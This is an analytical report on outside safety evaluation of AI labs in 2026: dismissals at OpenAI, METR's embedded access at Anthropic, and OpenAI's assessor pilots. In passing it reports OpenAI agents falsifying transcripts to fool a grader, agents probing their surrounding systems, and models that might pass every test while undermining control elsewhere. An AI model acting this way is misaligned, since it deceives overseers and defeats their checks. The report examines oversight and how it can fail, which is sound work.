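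It is unclear how much the dismissals have had this effect. The evidence comes mainly from the three researchers' accounts of what former colleagues told them. Zvi noticed that current employees had not commented publicly, which could reflect fear or ordinary caution about a personnel dispute. OpenAI says many of its researchers still work productively with outside safety organisations.

Companies can keep some information from evaluators and still tell staff clearly what they may share. When Anthropic gave METR employee-like access in October, it told staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures. OpenAI could have set similar limits in advance. If it did, it has not published the rule it says the three broke.

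### What whistleblower law protects

Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, is quoted by Nolan as saying that California protects whistleblowers from dismissal when they report internally or to the government or law enforcement, but not when they disclose information to the press or private third parties. METR and Redwood are private bodies, so on Bullock's reading, an employee who gives them confidential information has no statutory protection. Bullock knew of no other law that would help. He commented before the facts were clear and withheld judgement on whether the dismissals were right.

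The researchers also raised concerns with colleagues, a board member and executives at OpenAI. The law might protect those complaints, but the researchers would have to show that the complaints were connected to the dismissals, and OpenAI denies any connection. "Right to Warn" had also complained that whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity. That gap remains, since designing a model whose reasoning people cannot read may be dangerous without being illegal.

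An employee who talks to an evaluator therefore depends on the employer's permission. That permission is a weak safeguard because the company can later interpret it more narrowly. OpenAI told Axios in 2024 that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline", but a company hotline does not protect an employee whose job includes speaking to METR.

Bullock thought the law probably should not cover disclosures to outside safety groups. A broad exemption could let an employee pass trade secrets to any organisation that claimed to work on safety. A narrower law could protect honest answers to evaluators the company had given access, on subjects within the agreed scope of their work. That law would have covered Korbak's official work with METR, but perhaps not Balesni's proposal.

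In a letter dated 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three researchers had disclosed and to whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups.

### What became of the demands by December 2026

OpenAI's new rule on chain-of-thought monitoring largely meets the demand for better monitoring. But OpenAI had disregarded its employees' warnings and introduced the rule only after the breach, so the breach explains the change much better than the warnings do.

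OpenAI partly met the demand for embedded auditors. In October, it announced that it had run a pilot with METR and Redwood, though METR said the company had redacted some findings. OpenAI had made the underlying promise before the dismissals, but the three researchers' letter may have made it harder to abandon. Wiblin argues that AI companies fear losing staff who come to see them as the villains, which would also explain why OpenAI agreed so quickly with people it had just dismissed.

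OpenAI has at most partly met the request for clear rules on outside contacts. The pilot had rules for assessors' conversations with staff, but OpenAI has published no known general guidance for employees who deal with other safety groups. Its agreement on keeping models open to monitoring is also only a statement of intent, and the company has made no known commitment to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning.

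The call for pacing won support from chief executives, but no government-led slowdown followed. President Trump instead obtained a promise from the leading companies to "self-police". OpenAI did pause training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after further incidents involving its agents. The House Democrats want that pause to last until independent oversight is in place.

OpenAI is not known to have responded to Robinson's proposal to adopt the methods of aviation and nuclear engineering. The company has also not publicly explained what the three researchers did wrong. The House Democrats set a deadline of 13 November for answers to their questions, and no public reply is known.

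## METR's access to Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He urged AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry, and cooperation between countries. Amodei promised that Anthropic would take the first step, the only one that did not depend on rivals or governments.

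On 15 October, Anthropic announced that METR had employee-like access to the company. By then, METR had spent two months there on a separate project, assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It published that assessment on 5 November. Under the October terms, Anthropic can require only narrow redactions, but it could remove any non-public information from the November report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

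### The terms of 15 October

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. This should spare METR the main difficulty of the Hugging Face inquiry, which depended on records that OpenAI had selected.

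METR's access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (the model's design). Keeping customer data private protects people who have no part in the arrangement. The other exclusions could limit METR's evaluation more. After an accident, a company's lawyers may commission the most candid account of what went wrong, and legal privilege can then cover it. Architecture matters because the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October were worried about designs that hide a model's reasoning. An evaluator who cannot study the design may notice such a change only through its effects. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* mentions only "certain" architecture details, so METR may still be able to see others.

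Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions about the company's risks, incidents and practices. If Anthropic requires a redaction, METR can object publicly, as long as it does not reveal the redacted text. An objection might embarrass Anthropic, but readers would still have to decide whom to believe without seeing that text.

Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest.

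| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Information for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but with redactions that the evaluator may dispute in public | None announced |
| Third | Close to that of an employee | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review. For now, the company can block an unfavourable review of one of the most dangerous uses of its models. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face and working on an agreement with Faculty, Accenture's AI business.

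### The negotiations over publication

Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because the companies feared the findings would leak trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. The final terms support that account, since they let METR publish without prior approval.

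Another of Reuters' sources said that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, a new training method might make a model both more capable and harder to monitor. An evaluator would need to describe the method to explain the danger properly, but the description might help a competitor copy it.

METR published a proposal on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish on time, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms largely meet the last two requests. But encouraging employees to talk is weaker than guaranteeing them a private interview, particularly after the dismissals at OpenAI.

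The terms also let Anthropic choose its evaluators. Experts told Reuters they were worried about this at both companies. METR can publish a harsh finding, but Anthropic has not publicly guaranteed that it will invite METR back, and a company could favor a gentler evaluator without redacting anything.

### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's research data

From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's research and development. METR writes at the start of its report that it did this because extreme and risky capabilities could appear suddenly, before anyone had prepared for them, if AI systems considerably sped up the creation of their successors. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, on uncutnews.ch, carries the report in German translation.

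METR describes its access as unprecedented. Anthropic supplied figures on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and on reinforcement learning, the other main stage of training. It also shared how much computing power each stage used, test scores for internal models, its own analyses of acceleration, and forecasts for future models. METR interviewed the employees responsible for this work and looked at informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system.

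As in its other risk assessments, METR accepted no payment. Donations fund the organisation.

The assessors had reason to expect a smaller effect, because research usually yields less as the easier discoveries run out and progress in AI has depended heavily on adding computing power. For Anthropic's progress to speed up markedly, some other contribution would have had to grow a great deal. Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked for METR on the Hugging Face inquiry, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

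METR concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the METR staff on the project came to this view, but they disagreed among themselves and were very uncertain. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

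Secondary reports make that range sound more exact than it is. Zvi labels it a "CI" (confidence interval), and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the real figure could lie between 1.3 and 3. METR said it would not be surprised by either number. It did not calculate them as limits or say how likely the true figure was to fall between them.

### How METR arrived at 1.9

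METR did calculate a confidence interval for a narrower measure, the growth of Anthropic's scores on a capability index. The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or AECI, which combines a model's results on several benchmarks into a single score. The calculation has four steps:

1. Give each model an AECI score.
2. Arrange the scores by date, including those of models that Anthropic has not released.
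3. Estimate how many points the scores gained per year before October 2025, and how many they gained per year after it.
4. Divide the later rate by the earlier one.

In *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, Thomas illustrates the method with invented scores. If the index rose by 15 points a year before October 2025 and by 30 afterwards, the rate doubled. From Anthropic's real scores, METR estimated that the rate rose by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the company made as much progress in one year as it would have made in almost two years at its earlier pace.

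The ratio compares two speeds, so it does not imply that Anthropic's models became twice as capable in a year. A model with twice the score would also not necessarily be twice as useful.

The interval is wide because a developer finishes only a handful of major models in a year, and one unusually good or bad result can change the slope of the whole line. Thomas adds that the estimate varies even more with the other choices of method that METR examined.

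The estimate depends partly on which models are included. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their code names as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says their training ended in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Zvi writes that with public models alone, someone could still argue that Anthropic made one sudden jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. The internal models make that argument much harder, but outsiders cannot test them.

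The date of the break also affects the result. In the spring, Anthropic made a similar calculation for Mythos Preview. When it placed the break at its Opus 4.5 model, yearly growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points, a factor of 1.86. When it placed the break at the next model, Opus 4.6, the factor was 4.28. Only about two months separated Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so the later rate was based on a short period with one large gain. METR's break in October 2025 has a full year after it, so its result is much less sensitive to a single model.

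Finally, the answer depends on how typical the earlier period was. METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In Thomas's example, if a more typical rate had been 20 points a year instead of 15, a rise to 30 would be an acceleration of 1.5 times. A company can also grow quickly for a while by adopting methods its competitors already use, even if the industry as a whole moves no faster. The figure of 1.9 describes Anthropic and should not be applied to every frontier developer.

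The index covers tasks with results that are easy to check. METR says this could make the index overstate the real improvement, because much valuable work has no clear right answer. But METR also found signs that the index has sometimes understated how quickly the models' real-world effects were growing.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Anthropic was still adding computing power, but growth at the same rate as before would not make the line steeper.

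According to Infobae, METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but stressed that the number was very uncertain. Other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Thomas points out that nobody can rerun the year without the AI, and that methods, data and the way a company organises its research can all change at the same time.

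If Anthropic's old pace is set at 100 and its new pace at 200, AI supplying 80% of the increase would mean that the company would have reached 120 without the new gains from AI. Those gains would therefore have raised its pace by about two thirds. Researchers were already using AI models before October 2025, so the old pace included any help from those models, and AI's total effect may be larger.

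Anthropic's employees reported far bigger gains. In informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express reports. That was double the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into their answers and because one person's speed is different from a company's.

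Suppose an experiment takes 24 hours to write and 24 hours to run. If an assistant makes the writing 12 times faster, the writing takes two hours and the researcher finishes in 26 hours instead of 48, which is less than twice as fast. An honest report of a 12-fold gain in one part of the job could therefore be consistent with METR's estimate for the whole company.

METR's caution about the polls matches its criticism of Anthropic's staff survey in May. METR criticized that survey partly because its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It would have been inconsistent to trust a quick poll in November just because the answers pointed towards greater danger.

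METR also objected in May that AI could accelerate research substantially before automating it completely. That objection now looks more important. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's research was accelerating mainly because AI was helping people, and much less because AI was contributing fully autonomously, though it saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. A safety policy that takes effect only when AI replaces researchers would miss much of the acceleration that has already happened.

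METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It therefore saw a considerable risk that better models would speed up progress further. But the assessors said they were not confident in their final view of the bottlenecks, and they had changed their minds several times about individual ones as they received more detailed information. According to Zvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

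METR's evidence supports only a faster pace in one year at one company, with AI mostly as an assistant. Zvi writes that a "naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their successors without people, possibly less than a year away. But the step from assistance to fully autonomous research may depend on abilities that the AECI hardly measures.

### The August risk report and Anthropic's threshold

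On the same day, METR published a review of the risk report that Anthropic had released in August. Anthropic said in the report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its pace. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in this judgement. Its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning the models scored too well for the tests to measure further improvement.

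In earlier reviews, METR had mostly complained that Anthropic's evidence was too weak for its conclusions. This time, METR compared Anthropic's public report with a private version and other non-public data. It said publicly that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL.

METR and Anthropic both think that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, and both find the speedup hard to measure. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Some of the difference may come from timing, since METR's estimate is for October and two of the three newest internal models finished training around the time of the August report or after it.

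The figures may also conflict less than they seem to. In August, Anthropic compared the pace of its research with what it would be without AI. METR's doubling compares Anthropic's present pace with its past pace, whatever the cause. If AI's newer contribution raised the pace by about two thirds, as the 80% estimate implies, Anthropic's claim that AI had not yet doubled the speed could have been literally true. But METR also reported that its interviews and the staff surveys pointed to roughly a doubling from AI. These estimates are too uncertain for a twofold threshold to separate safe from unsafe very precisely.

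Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. After reading the policy and her colleagues' report, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed this threshold already. Her view is reasonable, given a finding that Anthropic made about two years' progress in one. A company that expected to cross the threshold later might interpret the same evidence differently by counting only the acceleration that AI caused.

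Crossing the threshold would not by itself stop the next model, because in February Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. The threshold is therefore useful mainly as an early warning, and much less useful if the company and its outside evaluator disagree about whether it has been crossed.

In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish promised a follow-up "in the coming weeks" that would contain Anthropic's own analysis of the speed of its progress, its position under the policy, and new steps to strengthen safety and security. He did not name the steps. Anthropic could settle part of the dispute by publishing the calculation it uses to decide whether it has crossed the threshold, with the data it considers safe to release.

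### What Anthropic redacted

METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk. It could also say whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether the findings depended significantly on the missing information, which they did. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered especially informative, including some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions.

METR added a table listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table was limited because METR could hardly describe some redactions without revealing what they concealed. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together. An outside scientist might have drawn a different conclusion from the same figures. METR acknowledged that the public would therefore have to trust its judgement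 far more than was ideal, given how much was at stake.

METR had been able to give a very different assurance in May. Its Frontier Risk Report on four companies said that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing else important to its conclusions. In the autumn, METR had deeper access to Anthropic than in May, but a smaller share of its findings became public.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the information was commercially sensitive, and that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He called this a trade-off and thought Anthropic had made the right decision, but said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

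The safety argument is serious. If a particular method lets AI improve AI research, publishing it could speed up every developer, including those with the weakest safeguards. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November, in what could be the largest offering ever. Outsiders can't tell from the blank passages whether Anthropic made each redaction for safety or commercial reasons.

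Anthropic is less likely to have been trying to hide an embarrassing result. It let METR publish criticism of its August report, as well as the finding that progress had doubled, which contrasted awkwardly with Amodei's call for a slowdown. Investors might even welcome evidence that a company is improving its products twice as fast. The redactions mainly prevent readers from checking why METR reached its conclusions.

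The October terms might have produced a fuller report, because they limit redactions to narrowly defined categories such as customer data, privileged material and certain details of architecture. Information about the growth of computing power, or about which kinds of research AI speeds up most, does not obviously belong in any of them. The next report will show how narrowly METR and Anthropic apply these categories.

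### Cotra's case for open evidence

Six weeks before the report appeared, Cotra set out the underlying disagreement in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Writing for herself and not for METR, she argued that it was too soon to talk about "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies. An auditor needs a precise claim and an accepted way of testing it. In her view, the companies' claims about loss of control are too general to confirm or refute, and no company makes a set of claims that covers all the important questions. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control.

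She therefore wanted outside investigators to work more like scientists, by forming hypotheses about the risk, looking for many kinds of evidence, and publishing as much of it as they could. Readers would still have to trust the investigators' honesty, but not their judgement on difficult questions.

Cotra expected open evidence to let companies learn one another's safety methods in enough detail to try them, which is socially and legally difficult to arrange in private. It would also let scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from faster development than company employees do, join the discussion. Readers could also judge the evaluators, since it is hard to tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one when only the verdict is published.

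She accepted that evaluators would sometimes have to leave out trade secrets. She cited the Hugging Face report as an example of what was still possible. It had a long appendix on methods, although the investigators did not share the instructions they had given their AI tools. She thought a careful reader of that report could interpret the incident about as well as she could.

The November report fell short of this standard, as METR itself said, using Cotra's term "evidence transparency". Anthropic's case for secrecy is also strongest on this subject. A company can publish how it monitors its agents without helping anyone build a more powerful model, but a detailed account of why its research has accelerated may show others how to do the same, even as it provides evidence of danger. The first benefit Cotra lists, that competitors learn from what a company publishes, becomes a drawback when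 they learn how to move faster.

Her argument supports caution about verdicts more than it supports postponing all verification. Some of Anthropic's promises are precise enough to check now, such as publishing its risk reports on schedule and following its own approval procedure before using a new model internally. METR's staff could verify whether it keeps these promises without settling how likely a loss of control is. But there is still no agreed standard for judging whether Anthropic's safeguards are adequate, and giving an evaluator more access does not create one.

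A second evaluator with access to the same material could offer a partial remedy. It could report whether it would have drawn METR's conclusions from the redacted evidence, without publishing that evidence. This would protect the public against a mistake by one organisation but do little for the outside scientists whom Cotra wants to involve.

### Whether six people are enough

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the October arrangement is far too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared METR's staff to the government examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Krell replies that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of experience of the process. METR's six have to keep up with internal reviews, training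 records, incident reports and test results while designing their own tests, and he expects some material to go unread. He wants Anthropic to admit more evaluators as its models become more capable.

Another weakness of the comparison with banks is that METR works at Anthropic because the company invited it, whereas a bank examiner has legal authority and the bank cannot choose a different one.

John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more enthusiastic, calling the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. He said few companies voluntarily give outsiders this much access, and he hoped other frontier developers would do the same.

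METR's earlier work suggests that a small team can discover a lot if its question is narrow. The three Hugging Face investigators made their discoveries in six days at OpenAI, a total of 18 working days. If METR's six employees work full time at Anthropic, they put in more than 100 working days a month. They can also return to a doubtful record the following week, while the investigators at OpenAI would have had to arrange another trip.

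But the same investigation supports Krell, since the team had to leave most of the reading to an AI model. At Anthropic, METR had 11 weeks for one main question and still changed its mind repeatedly about bottlenecks. Six people can probably investigate a few specific risks well at once, but they cannot promise that nothing important is happening elsewhere in the company, and a report that raises no concerns should not persuade anyone of that.

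Staff numbers are also only part of the difficulty, because METR's staff would not replace experts in biological weapons or computer security. Anthropic has SecureBio for biology, but only in the first tier. Adding a few more specialists with the same publication rights as METR might help more than doubling METR's team.

### What prompted the access

METR began assessing Anthropic's research speed on 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay, so the company's September pledge did not cause the assessment. McCandlish says Anthropic started the process with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating, and that the work is separate from the pledge. METR's criticism of Anthropic's evidence on this question, in its May review, is a likely influence. There is no sign that employees' public criticism led to the assessment.

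The embedded access in October followed from Amodei's pledge, which had several causes. Cotra attributes the growing support for a slowdown to the summer's incidents and the apparent acceleration of progress. Insiders probably also influenced the pledge's timing and language, since Amodei made it days after Jacob Coxon's resignation and about six weeks after "Pacing the Frontier", whose key word he adopted.

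Anthropic also had political and commercial reasons to keep its promise quickly. It had signed the White House accord on independent evaluations at the end of September, and a respected outside evaluator could reassure investors before the share offering. The timing is consistent with these motives, but no published account shows how much they influenced Anthropic's leaders.

METR's negotiators probably deserve much of the credit for the freedom to publish. Reuters' reporting may have added pressure in the final days, but its source said Anthropic had already become more open. Anthropic needed an evaluator whose reputation would make the promise credible, and METR could have refused worse terms.

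## OpenAI's pilot with four outside assessors

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised on X that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Anthropic's chief executive promised the same day to let outside evaluators work inside his company. On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

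The pilots let outsiders examine how OpenAI trains its models, which the Hugging Face inquiry in August did not cover. But critics say the access is much narrower than an employee's. Transluce, one of the four assessors, agrees, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls the group's access "not comparable" to what Altman's phrase describes.

### The September document

OpenAI began to turn the promise into rules on 22 September, when it published a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) highlights two definitions that the rest of OpenAI's document depends on. A safety claim is a specific statement about a model that bears on its safety and can be tested with evidence. Whoever makes the claim should state which dangers and circumstances it covers, what it assumes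 and where it stops holding. A safety case combines such claims into a single argument that the company is adequately controlling the risks of an activity, and it must also state what remains uncertain and how much risk is left.

A safety claim must be specific enough that evidence could show it to be false. "No agent reached the internet during this training run" would count, because network records could disprove it, but "This model is safe to train" would be too vague. A safety case for the run might combine the claim about internet access with others about monitoring and how staff respond to alerts.

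The document lists four areas for outside review. One is the safety cases, which cover training through public release. OpenAI expected several assessors to divide these up by expertise. They would check whether the evidence supports the claims, whether staff kept to the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewarded deception or getting around restrictions. Another is safeguards. OpenAI wanted assessors to test whether people could bypass a system's protections, and to have "grey box" access, which usually means partial knowledge of how the system works inside.

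The work follows seven principles. Constantin reports that the developer gets time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it, and may request redactions.

Ahmad's document describes access by its purpose, which is to let assessors challenge OpenAI's assumptions and reach their own conclusions. This is a looser standard than Altman's, which could be checked by comparing what assessors and employees can open. Deciding whether an assessor has enough access for a given purpose takes judgement, and in the pilots OpenAI makes that decision.

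### What the four assessors will examine

| Assessor | Main question | Staff and length | Access | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models try to undermine their developer's control, and would OpenAI notice? | Six people, four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, approved staff | Two public reports |
| Transluce | Do OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating? | Number of staff not given; six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety-case documents | A public report on released models, and a full version for OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee |
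| METR | Did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run in ways its monitors missed? | Not known | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Published findings, after redactions |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models as they train? | Not known | Internal models and systems | Findings for OpenAI's own researchers, some of them published |

Apollo Research has the most ambitious known plan. Six people working full time for four months would put in about 500 working days, compared with 18 for the three Hugging Face investigators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team will study models during training, in tests and in use inside OpenAI. The team's first report will cover the incentives that training creates, and the second will cover tests, internal deployment and whether OpenAI could detect a model's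 intentions from its reasoning.

Apollo Research already knows OpenAI's methods well. The two organisations have stress-tested training meant to prevent scheming. They have also shown that models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what users ask for as reinforcement learning progresses. This experience should save time, but it also means Apollo may have to judge techniques it helped develop or study.

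Transluce will mainly assess OpenAI's tests, not the models. OpenAI uses these tests after the main stage of training to look for problems such as deception and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without properly doing the task. If the tests miss such behaviour, a good result provides little reassurance. Transluce's staff will read transcripts from earlier training and test runs. They can also read the models' raw chains of thought and try some of their own tests on the available models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. The six weeks amount to about 30 working days, minus holidays, which is more than the 20 days that AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard, describes as often necessary. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

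METR's main task is to look for misconduct in one very large training run. OpenAI chose the run, but METR would set its own priorities within it and could change its searches and experiments as it learned more. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that METR will be able to sample the relevant records. Sampling is much better at finding common misbehaviour than rare misbehaviour. Suppose one transcript in 100,000 contains a serious attempt at sabotage. If METR read 10,000 transcripts chosen at random, it would have about a 10% chance of seeing one. OpenAI's monitoring records should help METR decide where to look, but they are least useful for finding what the monitors missed. METR has also stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring and has preliminarily agreed to do so again.

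OpenAI admits in a footnote that the work will be "less expansive" than the alignment assessment METR proposed in October. METR wrote there that outsiders would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes both documents.

Goodfire's pilot is the least like an external audit. Its researchers will study the internal workings of models to monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour, and their main audience is OpenAI's staff. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes the help. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than \$5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but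 its published findings are best read as research done with OpenAI, because nobody has asked it to judge whether the company's safety claims are true.

### Apollo's claim-based design

Apollo Research set out what it wanted from embedded evaluations in three essays in late September and early October. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) applies the group's argument against relying on final-checkpoint tests to the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The paper concludes that evaluators need "employee-equivalent access".

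The next day, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed building each evaluation around the developer's safety claims. The developer states a claim, and the evaluator tries to confirm or refute it. Apollo calls its principles a minimal starting point, and many of them come from independent auditing in other high-stakes industries.

The third essay, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), supplies the claims. It concentrates on "subversion", in which a model tries to undermine the measures that keep it, or the models that follow it, aligned and under control. Apollo thinks a company can safely continue developing frontier AI only if it can confidently make four claims:

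1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
4. If the model's reasoning contained plans for subversion, the company would detect them.

OpenAI adopted nearly the same list for the pilot. The main change is to the second claim, which in OpenAI's version is only that strong tests do not elicit subversion. This is easier to defend because it would be true even if a model recognised every test, behaved well in all of them, and tried to undermine its developer elsewhere.

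To check the first claim, Apollo could look for training tasks in which a model might earn a reward by disabling a monitor. It could then read transcripts to see whether any model did so, and compare earlier and later checkpoints to see whether the behaviour became more common. One clear example could refute the claim. Finding none would make the claim more credible but would not prove it, since the search might have missed something.

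This design partly answers Ajeya Cotra's objection that companies' claims about loss of control are too general for anyone to audit. Apollo's four claims are much more precise than "the risk is very low", and the public could easily understand a refutation. But assessors will naturally spend their time on the agreed claims, and may not look at something more dangerous elsewhere in the company.

Apollo's findings will also depend heavily on what counts as subversion. In July, some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts in small experiments aimed at the program that graded their work. If that program counts as a control mechanism, the third claim is already false for the model that powered most of those agents. OpenAI has also said it sometimes rewarded agents in training for probing the systems around them, which raises the same difficulty for the first claim. Apollo may be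 studying different models, but it will have to decide whether behavior like this is subversion.

Apollo warned in September that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. OpenAI has made no known commitment to stop training or withdraw a model if Apollo refutes one of the four claims, even though, by Apollo's reasoning, OpenAI could not then safely continue.

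### The rules for working inside OpenAI

OpenAI groups its rules under six headings, from scoping to publication. The terms differ between assessors, and those for Apollo and Transluce are the best known.

Scoping determines which question an assessor works on and which records it receives. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. In Apollo's pilot, according to Mother Jones, OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. The intellectual property exception could matter a great deal because Apollo's first report is about training, and a company's training methods are among its most valuable secrets.

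The assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI supplies Transluce with devices, workspace and computing power but does not pay Transluce or its staff. Keeping the work on site reduces the risk of someone stealing an unreleased model. It may also make it easier for OpenAI to see which records the assessors open, and so to infer what they suspect.

If Transluce disagrees with a decision on access or redactions, it first raises it with its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that can delay a model's release. If that does not settle the dispute, Transluce can approach the committee directly. This lets the assessor bypass managers who might be embarrassed by a finding, though the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance.

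OpenAI also controls much of the contact between assessors and its staff. Apollo may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches an Apollo researcher, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved.

Apollo also cannot publish information based on these conversations unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may misremember or repeat a rumour, but it also lets OpenAI keep a true statement out of a report if Apollo cannot find other evidence for it.

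The protocols also cover conflicts of interest, with disclosures and "cool off periods". A cooling-off period usually prevents people from moving directly between an evaluator and a company it has judged, since an assessor might otherwise soften a finding in the hope of a job. OpenAI must approve each of Transluce's embedded staff and can screen them for conflicts of interest, security and confidentiality. Apollo Research has its own rule barring anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it.

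Apollo and Transluce write their own reports, but OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information. It may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just for being unfavourable. This power may be stronger than the word "request" suggests, because Transluce expects that redactions could stop it from sharing some of its evidence. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

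These terms are still better than the ones OpenAI published a year earlier. The sample contracts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required outside testers to get written approval before publishing anything. They also treated the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement as confidential. Apollo can now publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency" and considers essential to the pilot. Transluce will report its conditions in the AEF-1 format. But the ban on publishing results about internal models keeps one of the most restrictive parts of the old contracts.

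### How a finding could reach the public, or fail to

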